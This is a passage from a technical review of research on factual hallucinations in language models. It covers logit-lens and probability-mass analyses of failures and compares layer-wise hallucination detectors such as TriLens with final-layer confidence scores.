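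In the main models, this edit put the gold token first in 83.0–92.2% of failures, compared with at most 0.6% for a random move of the same size. Setting the rival's support to its typical level in successful runs did so in only 2.6–7.6%, so an unusually strong rival was probably not the main obstacle in most failures. The first edit's success rate varied more in the Qwen3 models, from 47.0% with 0.6 billion parameters to 85.4% with 14 billion.

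The edit itself supplies the answer, so these high recovery rates don't show that the models nearly had it. The edit also works when the middle layers show no sign of the answer. The researchers paired each failure that was readable under the logit lens with an unreadable one that had a similar margin. In the main models, the edit recovered 75–87% of the readable failures and 83–97% of the unreadable ones. Their code may have mixed up some repeated questions in this comparison, but the Qwen3 runs, which don't have that problem, gave results in the same direction.

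The reason may be partly arithmetic. If two failures have the same margin, the one with the higher gold logit also has a higher rival logit, so raising the gold logit to a fixed level is less likely to be enough to overtake it. Ruscio and Thompson caution that their data do not establish this explanation.

After the edit, the first token was right in 82.7–92.5% of the failures, but when the models continued writing, the full answer was right in only 30.5–38.0%. This suggests that in many failures the model lacked the fact or could not retrieve the rest of it, because correcting the first token should usually have been enough if the model had the whole fact and had only chosen the wrong first token. The corrected token may also have helped the models guess some of the right answers, since a first token such as "Mass" leaves few options when the question asks for a US state.

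### Common words and prompt formats

One possible reason for weak support is that the output matrix favours common words. Ruscio and Thompson averaged the final states over all 500 questions and calculated the logits that this average state would produce. These logits favoured the rival over the gold token in 66.9–82.1% of failures and had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.57 with log token frequency. This preference for common words may contribute to errors, but removing the direction associated with frequency recovered the right first token in only 1.7–5.4% of failures, compared with 0.5–2.1% for a random change of the same size.

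Another experiment used questions that a model answered correctly in one prompt format and wrongly in another, such as one with the labels "Question" and "Answer" and one with "Q" and "A". These cases resemble known-fact hallucinations, although the prompts differed only in formatting and instructions. The researchers copied the state at the last prompt position from the successful run into the failing one, at the start of the last quarter of the layers. The model then chose the right first token in 55.6–88.9% of cases, compared with 0–12.0% when the copied state came from a different question.

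In these pairs, the difference that decided the outcome was usually present before the last quarter of the model's layers. This counts against explanations in which the failing run's state is as good as the successful run's until late layers make it worse. But the copied state may already have contained the answer, so the experiment doesn't show what the failing run lacked or where it went wrong.

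Copying only the outputs of the late MLP blocks from the successful run recovered 50.0–90.0% of cases. Late MLP blocks can therefore help produce the right answer in some runs, although they appeared to work against it in the failed runs that Jiang and colleagues studied.

### When the right answer has several spellings

A gold-token trajectory follows one spelling of the answer, but a model may divide its probability among several. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, add them together:

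P_mass = Σ p(v), summed over every token v in S

S is the set of tokens, usually 12–20, that begin an accepted name for the right answer, including variants with different capitalisation, and p(v) is the probability of token v. The researchers measure P_mass at the output rather than after each layer, so it shows only where the right answer's trajectories end.

Their example is a question whose answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The tokens that could begin the right answer have a total probability (P_mass) of 0.501, including 0.244 for "Saint", 0.131 for "C" and 0.115 for "St". Greedy decoding still chooses "Mos", the beginning of "Moscow", because it is the most probable single token at 0.312. Tracking only "Saint" across layers would miss about half of P_mass.

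The researchers tested nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models on 3,000 short questions each, with accuracies from 8.3% to 44.7%. They call a wrong answer a commitment failure if P_mass was at least 0.2 when the model began its answer. The share of such failures rose with model size in both families:

| Model | Wrong answers with P_mass of at least 0.2 | Share of these whose first token was in S |
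|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 16% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41% | 85% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 47% | 78% |

Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the share, but it still rises with model size, from about 7% in the smallest models to 36–37% in the largest. The Qwen 9B and 72B models come from different generations, so size is not the only difference between them.

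### Right first token, wrong answer

About 80% of commitment failures begin with a token that could also begin the right answer. In one example, the right answer is Adam Smith and the model answers "Adam Levine". Both answers start with "Adam", so the emitted token and the gold token have the same trajectory. That trajectory may rise just as it would in a correct answer, because the error comes only with the next token.

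This is a serious gap in first-token methods. Based on Yeom and colleagues' counts, such cases make up 12–14% of all wrong answers in the two smallest models and 35–37% in the two largest. The first token's probability may still be lower than usual in some of them, but its trajectory can't show when the wrong surname became more probable than the right one.

These cases also make it hard to interpret P_mass as a measure of knowledge. The probability on "Adam" may have reflected support for Adam Levine from the start. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that words such as "Saint" and "Sir" begin many names, and that P_mass cannot distinguish belief in the right answer from support for another name that starts the same way. "The" creates the same problem if an accepted answer is "The Beatles" and the model names The Rolling Stones. The 16–47% figure therefore probably overstates how often a model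 gives the right answer substantial probability and then answers wrongly.

A stricter group includes only wrong answers where P_mass is at least 0.2 but the model's first token could not begin any accepted name. This group makes up 2.9–10.2% of wrong answers. According to the abstract, failures occur because the right answer's probability is split among several spellings, as with Saint Basil's Cathedral. In Qwen3.5-9B, the most probable spelling of the right answer had an average probability of 0.26 in this group and 0.78 in correct answers that met the same P_mass threshold.

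But the two groups are not comparable, even though both meet the same threshold. An appendix gives an average P_mass of about 0.26 for the failures and 0.79 for the correct answers, so the groups differ mostly in the right answer's total probability, not in how the model divides it among spellings. In the two largest instruction-tuned models, a single spelling typically has about 99% or more of the right answer's probability in these failures. Grouping similar tokens before choosing corrected only 1.8–2.4% of these failures in the two models, and 5.7–6.7% in their base versions. The right answer usually loses because another token has more probability than all of the right answer's spellings combined.

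Instruction tuning does not seem to explain why the largest models have so many commitment failures, because their base versions have similar rates of 40% and 42%. Tuning does change the probability of the wrong first token in the stricter group, which rises with model size in the instruction-tuned models (from 0.31 to 0.57 for Qwen and from 0.33 to 0.49 for Llama) but stays near 0.3 in most base models. Even in the large instruction-tuned models, the right answer in this group still has at least a fifth of the probability.

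Yeom and colleagues also report results for full-sentence answers, but inconsistently. The main text gives an average P_mass of 0.77 for hallucinated answers at the point where the model names its answer, while an appendix describes it as near zero throughout. The evidence from short answers does not depend on this result.

### Do later layers suppress the right answer?

The idea that later layers can override a right answer is older than the 2024 study of known-fact hallucinations. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models a series of worked examples before each new question, with correct labels in some series and false labels in others. Predictions decoded from early layers were similar in both cases, but beyond a certain depth they diverged, and accuracy fell in the runs with false examples. They identified late attention heads that copied false labels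 from the examples, and disabling these heads reduced the effect.

This is good evidence that late layers can replace a better intermediate prediction with a worse one. However, the false examples gave the model a pattern to copy. A model that gets a birthplace wrong when asked a plain question has no such examples to copy, so its error may have a different cause.

Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, reports a large late preference for wrong answers over right ones, but Marín supplied the wrong answers. The study used 300 questions on finance, medicine and transport. One asks whether a 68-year-old retired client should choose high-yield bonds at 8% or treasury bonds at 4%. Marín appended the right answer to the prompt in one run and a wrong answer in another, each as a single token, and then applied the logit lens at the position of the appended token. The commitment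 ratio compares the probabilities of the two answers:

κ = p_right / (p_right + p_wrong)

A ratio of 0.5 means the right and wrong answers are equally probable. After a wrong token, the average ratio fell as low as 0.08 in LLaMA-2 13B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B, so the wrong answer was about 11.5 times as probable as the right one. The lowest values in three other models were 0.13, 0.25 and 0.32.

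At that position, though, the model is predicting what comes after the answer. The low ratio may mean only that the state still contains the word the model has just read. Belrose and colleagues found that in some models the logit lens often returns the current input token. Marín's results fit this explanation, especially in Gemma 2 2B, where both extremes occur at the last layer. There the token Marín appended has nearly the same share of the two answers' combined probability whether it is right (93%) or wrong (92%).

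Marín acknowledges that the data cannot show whether the models are rejecting a wrong answer or conforming to the appended token. The study did not include a control with an unrelated appended token, which would help to separate the two. Copying states from the right run into the wrong one, one layer at a time, did not consistently restore the right answer at any layer in LLaMA-2 13B or Mistral 7B. The ratio of 0.08 is therefore not evidence that models suppress right answers in their own hallucinations.

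A study of letter counting comes closer because the models produced the wrong answers themselves. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models questions such as how many times "i" appears in "distribution". The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and most models were right only about a third of the time, as they would be by guessing. Yet linear probes recovered the right count from the state at the word's last token with over 80% accuracy in most layers.

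The probes did worse at the last prompt position, where the model predicts its answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, their accuracy there was below 80% at every layer. Some of the information may therefore never reach that position, and this loss would happen before any suppression in the late layers.

To look for suppression, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens to about 100 wrong answers per model and measured the gap between the emitted count and the right one:

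Δ_p = p(emitted) − p(right)

The gap grew mainly in the last two layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final attention block added about 9 percentage points and the final MLP block about 8. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, almost all of the late increase came from the final MLP block, which added about 7.5 points.

This gap can grow even if the right answer's probability doesn't fall. Suppose the answers 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35, and 2 is right. If the final layer changes these to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the gap between 1 and 2 grows from 0.05 to 0.30, though the probability of 2 stays the same.

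The final layer may also promote a default answer regardless of the question. Qwen2.5-3B answered "1" to nearly every question. A layer that always promotes "1" would seem to suppress the right answer when that answer is 2 or 3, and to support it when it is 1. The measurements included only wrong answers, so they leave out the cases in which this tendency helps.

Activation patching provides some support for suppression. Datta and colleagues copied the output of one attention head in Qwen2.5-3B's final layer from a prompt the model answered correctly into an altered version of that prompt. This reduced the model's preference for the original prompt's right count by about 10–15% of the difference between the two prompts, so the head seems to suppress some right answers. But counting letters is a different task from recalling a fact, and a default such as "always answer 1" has no obvious equivalent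 when the question asks for a birthplace.

### Absent knowledge, weak support or suppression?

Most of the PopQA failures most likely happened because the model didn't know the answer. In the main models, the trained probe's rate of finding the right answer in these failures was only 14–21 percentage points higher than its random-label control's. Changing the prompt format rarely helped either. Out of 500 questions, each model answered only 18–45 correctly in one format and wrongly in another. Even when the researchers forced the right first token, most models failed to complete the right answer more than half the time.

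These results don't prove that the knowledge was missing. The readers examined only the last prompt position, and a fact could be present at the subject's tokens without reaching that position. The alternative formats also kept the question's wording, and rewording it might have prompted the right answer more often.

Weak support fits a substantial minority of errors. These include the readable failures, because removing the decoded evidence in Ruscio and Thompson's provisional test lowered the right answer's final margin. The stricter group in the P_mass study looks similar, since the right answer has at least a fifth of the probability but another token has more. Cases in this stricter group are more common in larger models, rising from about 3% of errors in the smallest models to 6% in Qwen2.5-72B and 10% in Llama-3.1-70B.

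Active suppression is the explanation with the least evidence for the factual errors this reference covers. Demonstrating it would require showing that the right answer gains strong support and then loses it, and that the model answers correctly once the responsible blocks are disabled. Halawi and colleagues came closest to this, but they used prompts containing false examples. Jiang and colleagues plotted the right answer's probability rising and then falling for one factual error. This is weaker evidence, since they thought most failures were different and a token's probability can fall simply because another token gains support.

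### Why these measures cannot flag errors

Like gold-token trajectories, these measures all require knowing the right answer, so they can help explain a known error but cannot detect a new one. P_mass requires a list of accepted names, while the readers, the selection margin, the commitment ratio and Δ_p require the right token.

For Qwen3.5-9B, P_mass separates right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.806 for the probability of the generated tokens, but the comparison is unfair because P_mass uses the answer key. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest building S without the key, for instance by grouping the most probable tokens by meaning. That would produce a set of candidate answers, but a user would still not know which one was right.

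## Do detectors built on these trajectories beat final-layer confidence?

Detectors that read every layer usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than scores that use only the output, at least when trained and tested on the same dataset. The earlier layers' contribution to this advantage is less certain, because the output-only scores in these comparisons are often untrained. In the few published comparisons with the last layer alone, the gain ranges from zero to about 0.16 AUROC, depending on the model, the dataset and the classifier.

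Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier in 2024 but did not compare it with a last-layer score, so their work doesn't show whether these detectors beat final-layer confidence. Several later studies come closer to answering that question.

### How TriLens works

TriLens, the entropy-based detector that Yang and colleagues built, works in four steps:

1. Run the model once over a question followed by an answer.
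2. At every layer, apply the logit lens to the output of the attention block, the output of the MLP block and the residual stream.
3. Compute the entropy of each of the three resulting distributions.
4. Pass all the entropies to a small classifier, trained on answers already marked right or wrong.

A model with L layers therefore gives 3L numbers, so Llama-3-8B, with 32 layers, gives 96. The earlier three-token example has four residual-stream entropies. TriLens would add four for attention and four for the MLP, making 12.

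The main classifier is a neural network with three small hidden layers. Yang and colleagues also tried logistic regression, which gives each entropy one fixed weight. They expect the attention and MLP readings to sharpen together when both blocks support the same answer, and to stay spread out or sharpen at different depths when the model hallucinates. They caution that a reading of one block's output is not a prediction the model would make from that block alone.

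The method needs no extra samples from the model, but the readings add computation. For Llama-3-8B, each reading multiplies a vector of 4,096 numbers by an output matrix with about 128,000 rows. Ninety-six readings at one position take about 50 billion multiplications, roughly as many as the model needs to process six tokens.

### How TriLens compares with other detectors

Yang and colleagues ran the tests on three instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B) and four question-answering datasets. HaluEval contains hallucinated answers, SQuAD2 includes questions whose passage doesn't contain the answer, HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, and TriviaQA has trivia questions without a passage. They used about 10,000 examples from each dataset, half of them hallucinated, and trained on 80%. The table shows the AUROC averaged over the 12 combinations of model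 and dataset.

| Detector | What it reads | Trained | Mean AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Check | Attention statistics | No | 0.55 | 0.51–0.59 |
| Perplexity | Output probabilities of the whole text | No | 0.63 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Length-normalised entropy | Average output entropy over the text | No | 0.68 | 0.59–0.74 |
| SEP | Hidden states | Yes | 0.69 | 0.61–0.77 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states | Yes | 0.77 | 0.70–0.83 |
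| ICR Probe | Updates to the residual stream | Yes | 0.79 | 0.74–0.84 |
| TriLens | Entropies at every layer | Yes | 0.91 | 0.81–0.94 |

TriLens had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, where SAPLMA scored 0.830 and TriLens 0.810. With logistic regression in place of the neural network, TriLens averaged 0.878 and beat the ICR Probe in every combination. Its lead over that detector therefore does not depend on a flexible classifier.

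Yang and colleagues then removed parts of the input to see which readings mattered. The residual stream's entropies alone gave an average AUROC of 0.868, compared with 0.910 when the attention and MLP entropies were included. Giving the logistic regression three copies of the residual entropies, to match the size of the full input, made almost no difference, so the attention and MLP readings seem to add information. Adding a measure of how much those two readings disagreed at each layer raised the AUROC by only 0.001 on average.

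They also tested a feature borrowed from DoLa, a decoding method that contrasts the predictions of different layers. The feature is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence, between each layer's logit-lens distribution and the final layer's. With the same neural network, this feature scored 0.76 on HaluEval, 0.85 on SQuAD2, 0.89 on HotpotQA and 0.87 on TriviaQA. TriLens scored 0.91, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.89 on the same datasets, and adding the DoLa feature to it changed the average by less than 0.001.

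The comparison favours TriLens because it uses three numbers per layer and the DoLa feature uses one. The TriLens scores match those for Llama-3-8B in the main results. For that model, the residual entropies alone also give one number per layer. They scored 0.854 on TriviaQA, slightly below the DoLa feature's 0.868, but did better than it on the other three datasets.

No single layer worked best across all models and datasets. When Yang and colleagues scored answers by the residual entropy at one layer at a time, the last layer was best for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on both HotpotQA and TriviaQA. On SQuAD2, however, the best layer was the fifth of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and the third of 42 in Gemma-2-9B. A detector that measures a change at a fixed layer would therefore need a different layer for each model and possibly for each kind of question.

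TriLens lost some accuracy when trained on one dataset and tested on another, but its mean AUROC was still 0.85, against 0.74 for the ICR Probe and 0.68 for SAPLMA. This transfer test did not include a last-layer score, which might have transferred just as well.

### Supplied answers and the model's own answers

According to its appendix, TriLens used teacher forcing on at least part of its test data, meaning that the model processed a text that already included the answer and didn't choose any of the tokens. On that data, TriLens solved a different problem from the one users have, which is knowing whether an answer the model chose is correct.

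Yang and colleagues used the labels that came with HaluEval and SQuAD2. The wrong answers in HaluEval were therefore supplied with the dataset, and the SQuAD2 labels reflect whether a passage answers the question. For HotpotQA and TriviaQA, the researchers mention a fixed preprocessing procedure but do not say whether the tested model wrote the answers. In explaining their method, they refer to a "forced context" that fixes the output on a wrong token, which suggests that these answers were also supplied.

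A detector can measure different things when the dataset supplies the answers than when the model generates them. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the state at the last prompt position is the same whichever answer follows. If a dataset pairs a question with one right and one wrong answer, only the states inside or after the answer can differ. Those states depend on the supplied text, so high entropy there may reflect the answer's surprising content, its style or its length, none of which shows how the model would have arrived at that answer by itself.

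On HaluEval, the second of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers separated the two groups best of any single layer, with an AUROC of 0.70. In experiments by Geva and colleagues, models extracted facts in the upper layers, so a difference this early more likely comes from the wording of the text than from recall.

A detector trained on supplied errors could still work on a model's own errors, but its AUROC could fall. Under greedy decoding, a model generates its most probable token at every step, whereas a supplied wrong answer may contain tokens that the model would never have generated. Anyone planning to use TriLens should first test it on answers generated by the model they plan to use it with.

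### How much do the earlier layers add to TriLens?

TriLens beats output entropy averaged over the text by a mean of 23 points, but this gap overstates the value of the earlier layers. On TriviaQA with Llama-3-8B, the averaged output entropy has an AUROC of 0.593, while the last-layer entropy from TriLens's own readings has an AUROC of 0.834. Both come from the end of the model, so the difference must come from where in the text the researchers read the entropy or how they combined the readings, not from layer depth.

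Yang and colleagues did not directly compare the last layer alone with the full trajectory, but their appendix gives the AUROC of the best single layer, which in four cases was the last. The table compares those four cases with the results for several layers. It includes two neural-network results for the residual stream, one from the ablation and one from a later control experiment, because they differ considerably.

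| AUROC | Llama-3-8B, HotpotQA | Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer residual entropy alone | 0.864 | 0.834 | 0.760 | 0.720 |
| Residual entropies, all layers, logistic regression | 0.872 | 0.839 | 0.799 | 0.738 |
| Residual entropies, all layers, neural network (ablation) | 0.912 | 0.854 | 0.888 | 0.763 |
| Residual entropies, all layers, neural network (control) | 0.861 | 0.831 | 0.838 | 0.733 |
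| All three kinds of entropy, logistic regression | 0.925 | 0.870 | 0.875 | 0.778 |
| All three kinds of entropy, neural network (main result) | 0.943 | 0.886 | 0.924 | 0.810 |

With logistic regression, the residual trajectory adds less than 1 point over the last layer in Llama-3-8B and 2 to 4 points in Qwen2.5-7B. With the neural network, it adds 2 to 13 points in the ablation, but in the control experiment it adds 8 points in one case, 1 in another, and nothing in Llama-3-8B. Yang and colleagues do not explain the difference between the two experiments, which is much larger than the variation they report between random seeds.

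The attention and MLP readings produce a steadier gain. Together with the residual entropies, they beat the last layer by 4 to 11 points, even with logistic regression. This is the paper's best evidence that a model's internals contain information its output does not. However, the evidence concerns the separate contributions of blocks, including some in the last layer, rather than the rise of an answer's probability with depth.

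These four cases are also the ones in which the last layer does best. On HaluEval and SQuAD2, no single layer exceeded 0.75, while logistic regression on the residual trajectory scored 0.77–0.85. The earlier layers clearly help there, but these are the datasets with supplied labels. Yang and colleagues also do not report whether the last-layer reading reproduced the model's own output, so double normalisation could have lowered its score.

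### Lens features on the models' own answers

*LLM Microscope* avoids the problem of supplied answers. The researchers asked six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models questions from TriviaQA and MMLU, and trained classifiers to predict whether each model's own answer was correct. From every layer's logit-lens distribution they took four features:

- its entropy
- the rank of the token the model went on to output
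- the negative logarithm of that token's probability, called its cross-entropy
- whether that token was among the most probable tokens that together make up 50%, 90%, 95% or 99% of the probability

They did the same with the tuned lens for the three Llama models, the only ones with trained lenses available. The classifier was a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. For comparison, they also trained forests on the hidden states themselves and on a measure of how much each MLP block changed the logit-lens distribution, and they asked the models to state their confidence from 0 to 100.

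| Input | TriviaQA AUROC | MMLU AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logit-lens features, all layers | 0.75–0.85 | 0.71–0.94 |
| Tuned-lens features, all layers (Llama models only) | 0.78–0.85 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Hidden state, best layer | 0.62–0.77 | 0.58–0.74 |
| Change made by each MLP block | 0.72–0.77 | 0.54–0.56 |
| Confidence the model states after answering | 0.51–0.78 | 0.50–0.63 |

The tuned lens never beat the logit lens, so its corrections for format did not help this classifier. Only Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.94 on MMLU, and the next highest result was 0.84. The abstract's figure of about 75% accuracy is less impressive for models that are usually right. On TriviaQA, the logit-lens classifier was 77.4% accurate for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 73.5% for always predicting the more common outcome.

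One line in an appendix lists "rank of the correct token" as a feature, but the definitions elsewhere use the output token. A feature based on the correct token would give the classifier information about the correct answer. The line is probably a wording error, because a classifier with that information should have scored much higher than 0.85.

The study also includes the closest thing to a direct test of the earlier layers. The researchers trained one forest on last-layer features and another on features from all the other layers. The forest without the last layer had the higher AUROC for all six models on both datasets, and on TriviaQA it did about as well as a forest trained on every layer. The study shows these results only as plotted curves and doesn't state the size of the gains.

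This is evidence that the earlier layers help, but the experiment could exaggerate their value. The reported settings let each tree grow until it fits its training data almost perfectly. With only a few last-layer features to split on, such trees may give erratic risk scores, which averaging over many layers would smooth out. A fair comparison would use the raw last-layer entropy or a simple classifier fitted to it, but the researchers report neither.

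The second problem is that the training and test questions came from the same dataset. Forests trained on a single early layer predicted correctness about as well as those trained on later layers, although an answer is unlikely to have reached the last position by then. Like the 2024 detector, a forest could therefore have learned which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong, rather than anything about how the model recalled the answer.

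In the forests trained on all layers, the last layer's entropy and cross-entropy were the most important features for every model, and the last five or so layers generally mattered more than the rest. Cross-entropy at the last layer is another form of the output probability, so the detector relied heavily on final-layer confidence even though it was trained on the whole trajectory.

### Judging whether a statement is true

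In *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories*, Lee and Yoshinaga (2026) tracked the logits of a few chosen words across a model's layers. The paper appeared without peer review in the proceedings of a Japanese conference on language processing. They gave six Llama and Qwen models 6,084 true and false statements from six domains, including cities and scientific facts, and told them to answer "True" or "False".

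At each layer, the researchers used the logit lens to obtain the logits for six words: "True", "Yes", "Correct", "False", "No" and "Incorrect". They averaged the logits for variants of each word, such as "true" and "TRUE", which left six numbers per layer. A small neural network predicted from these numbers whether the statement was true. They trained it on five domains and tested it on the sixth, which is a stricter test than a random split.

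| Model | Accuracy of the model's own reply | Logit trajectories | Best hidden-state layer (SAPLMA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.8% | 73.9% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 81.9% | 86.4% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.0% | 90.7% | 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 82.9% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.7% | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 89.9% | 90.8% |

The trajectories did almost as well as hidden states, which contain thousands of numbers. This suggests that the compression lost little relevant information. In Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier used only the first 21 of 32 layers and still slightly outperformed the model's final answer, so evidence about a statement's truth was apparently available well before the output.

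The gains over the model's own answer are large only for the smaller models. In the three most accurate models, they are about one point or less. Lee and Yoshinaga found that the models lean towards "True" in earlier layers before they settle on an answer. If some of this bias remains at the output, a simpler classifier trained on the last layer's six numbers might have achieved the same gains by requiring stronger evidence for "True", but the researchers did not test one.

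They also compared the curves for correct and incorrect judgements in Llama-3.2-3B. When the model was right, its chosen word quickly reached the top rank and the opposing word fell far behind. When it was wrong, the gap was smaller and the opposing word's rank varied more. This pattern resembles the sustained dominance that Jiang and colleagues describe, but low final confidence also appears as a smaller gap between "True" and "False".

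### Confidence at the first answer token

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested how far a detector can get with a single distribution from the last layer. They generate an answer by greedy decoding, skip any opening punctuation or label such as "Answer:", and take the probabilities of the K most likely tokens at the first position with real content. After rescaling these probabilities to sum to one, they compute

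φ = 1 − H / log K

where H is the entropy of the K rescaled probabilities. The score φ is 1 when a single token has all the probability and 0 when all K tokens are equally likely. They set K to 100. In the three-token example, with K equal to 3, the last layer's entropy of 0.13 gives a φ of 1 − 0.13/1.10, or about 0.88.

The score requires no training, lens or access to hidden states. Gabriel and Wang compared it with a method that takes much more computation. That method samples ten more answers, uses a second model to group those with the same meaning, and takes the share that agree with the original answer as its confidence score. They used 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA, and the models generated all the answers themselves.

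| Model | PopQA, φ | PopQA, sampling | TriviaQA, φ | TriviaQA, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.887 | 0.874 | 0.794 | 0.778 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.842 | 0.775 | 0.727 | 0.724 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.895 | 0.867 | 0.772 | 0.741 |
| Mean | 0.875 | 0.839 | 0.764 | 0.748 |

The first-token score was higher in all six comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in three. Gabriel and Wang reasonably conclude that it matches repeated sampling, with about one-eleventh of the generation compute. A logistic regression that used both scores improved on φ by an average of 2.1 points, so sampling added a little information.

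Their results apply to short answers from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-14B judged the answers and may have been more lenient towards the smaller Qwen model. Gabriel and Wang did not try other values of K or compare φ with the probability of the whole answer.

None of the trajectory studies above tests its detector against φ on the same questions, and Gabriel and Wang include no layer-wise detector. Comparing scores across papers is unreliable. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, the logit-lens features in *LLM Microscope* scored 0.826 and TriLens scored 0.810, compared with 0.772 for φ. But last-layer entropy, a measure similar to φ, scored 0.720 in the TriLens study for the same model and dataset, so the difference between two similar last-layer measures is about as large as the apparent advantage of the trajectories.

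### Errors made with confidence

Final-layer confidence cannot flag a wrong answer to which the model gives a high probability, so an internal signal would be most valuable for these errors. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) showed in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that models can make such errors even on questions they are able to answer correctly.

The researchers selected questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. They then asked the same questions after a short introduction. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, a student named Bob is taking a difficult test, and the text contains a few deliberate spelling mistakes. Some answers changed from right to wrong. These errors resemble known-fact hallucinations, except that only the text around the question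 varies.

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, its lead over the second most likely token, and the variety of meanings in repeated samples. For each measure, they chose the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the hallucinations were still above the threshold. Instruction tuning increased the certainty of hallucinations. In Mistral-7B, about 20% of hallucinations after the child's introduction had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while in the instruction-tuned version about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. Gemma-2-27B was no less certain of its errors than Gemma-2-9B.

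Any imperfect score leaves some errors above the threshold, so finding confident errors isn't enough to show a special kind of hallucination. Simhi and colleagues therefore checked whether the same questions produced confident errors after both introductions. When confidence was measured by first-token probability, 18–36% of the questions that produced confident errors after either introduction produced them after both, compared with 3–13% for randomly chosen hallucinations. The errors are clearly not random, but the overlap doesn't establish a separate mechanism, because a model may be more certain about some questions than others whatever the introduction.

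The study did not look at intermediate layers, so it does not show whether trajectories could identify these errors. The closest evidence, from *The Alignment Paradox*, is discouraging. Trajectories of right and wrong answers overlapped when the final probability was at least 0.95, although that study did not select errors about facts the model knew. *HACK* (2025) proposes sorting hallucinations by both knowledge and certainty, which would let researchers report results separately for confident errors about known facts.

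Cheang and colleagues offer an explanation for why internal signals might fail here. They argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on what it has learned about a subject, and not whether the answer is true. They trained separate detectors for associated hallucinations, which draw on a learned link to the subject, and for unassociated ones, and compared them with the probability of the answer token:

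| Signal | Associated, LLaMA-3-8B | Associated, Mistral-7B | Unassociated, LLaMA-3-8B | Unassociated, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| State at the subject | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject, all layers | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Last-layer state at the final token | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Output probability already detects unassociated hallucinations well, and the best internal signal adds 3 to 7 points. Internal signals beat output probability on associated hallucinations, but none exceeds 0.69. Fine-tuning also worked better on unassociated hallucinations. When the researchers trained LLaMA-3-8B to decline questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind. After similar training on associated hallucinations, it declined only 33%.

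The probability fails on associated errors partly because of how Cheang and colleagues selected them. Their test required a large change in the output distribution. Such a change is more likely when the model originally gave most of the probability to one answer, so the selection favours confident errors. The weak results for hidden states are more informative, because the classifiers could have used any consistent difference in those states.

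The strongest signal in the table comes from the last layer's hidden state, which contains thousands of numbers. The output probability is only one quantity computed from that state, so a detector can use information lost in the output probability without reading any earlier layer. Cheang and colleagues did not test trajectories, so their results do not show whether trajectories would add more.

The overall AUROC also depends on the mix of errors, because it is the average of the AUROCs for each kind of error, weighted by how common each kind is. Associated hallucinations made up 16% of LLaMA-3-8B's errors, so the answer-token probability would have an overall AUROC of about 0.80 (0.16 × 0.49 + 0.84 × 0.86). Among the most popular subjects, they made up about 29% of errors. If the AUROC for each kind stayed the same there, the overall AUROC would fall to about 0.75. A detector tested mostly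 on obscure subjects could therefore do worse than its test score suggests when users ask about famous ones.

### A test of what the earlier layers add

The decisive comparison uses two detectors on the same answers. One has only last-layer scores: the probability of the emitted token, its lead over the second most likely token, and the entropy or φ. The other has those scores plus the readings from earlier layers. The quantity of interest is

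Δ = AUROC(last layer + trajectory) − AUROC(last layer)

Gabriel and Wang used this approach to find out what repeated sampling adds to φ. The same approach would give a convincing result for trajectories only if the experiment also met several conditions.

The model should generate the answers itself, and both detectors should use the same type of classifier, tuned separately for each. Otherwise Δ could measure the benefit of training, or of a classifier suited to many inputs. A useful control would swap the earlier-layer readings between answers with nearly equal last-layer scores, then retrain the larger detector. This would keep the number of inputs the same but break the link between each answer and its trajectory. The detector trained on real trajectories should outperform the one trained on swapped trajectories.

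The test questions should come from relations and datasets absent from training. For example, a study could train on birthplaces and occupations and test on capitals, then train on PopQA and test on TriviaQA. If final-layer confidence scored 0.80 in every test, while the trajectory detector scored 0.85 on a random split and 0.80 on new relations, the extra 0.05 would reflect familiarity with the training relations and wouldn't help a user who asks about others. All wordings of a fact should also be kept together, either in the training set or in the test set.

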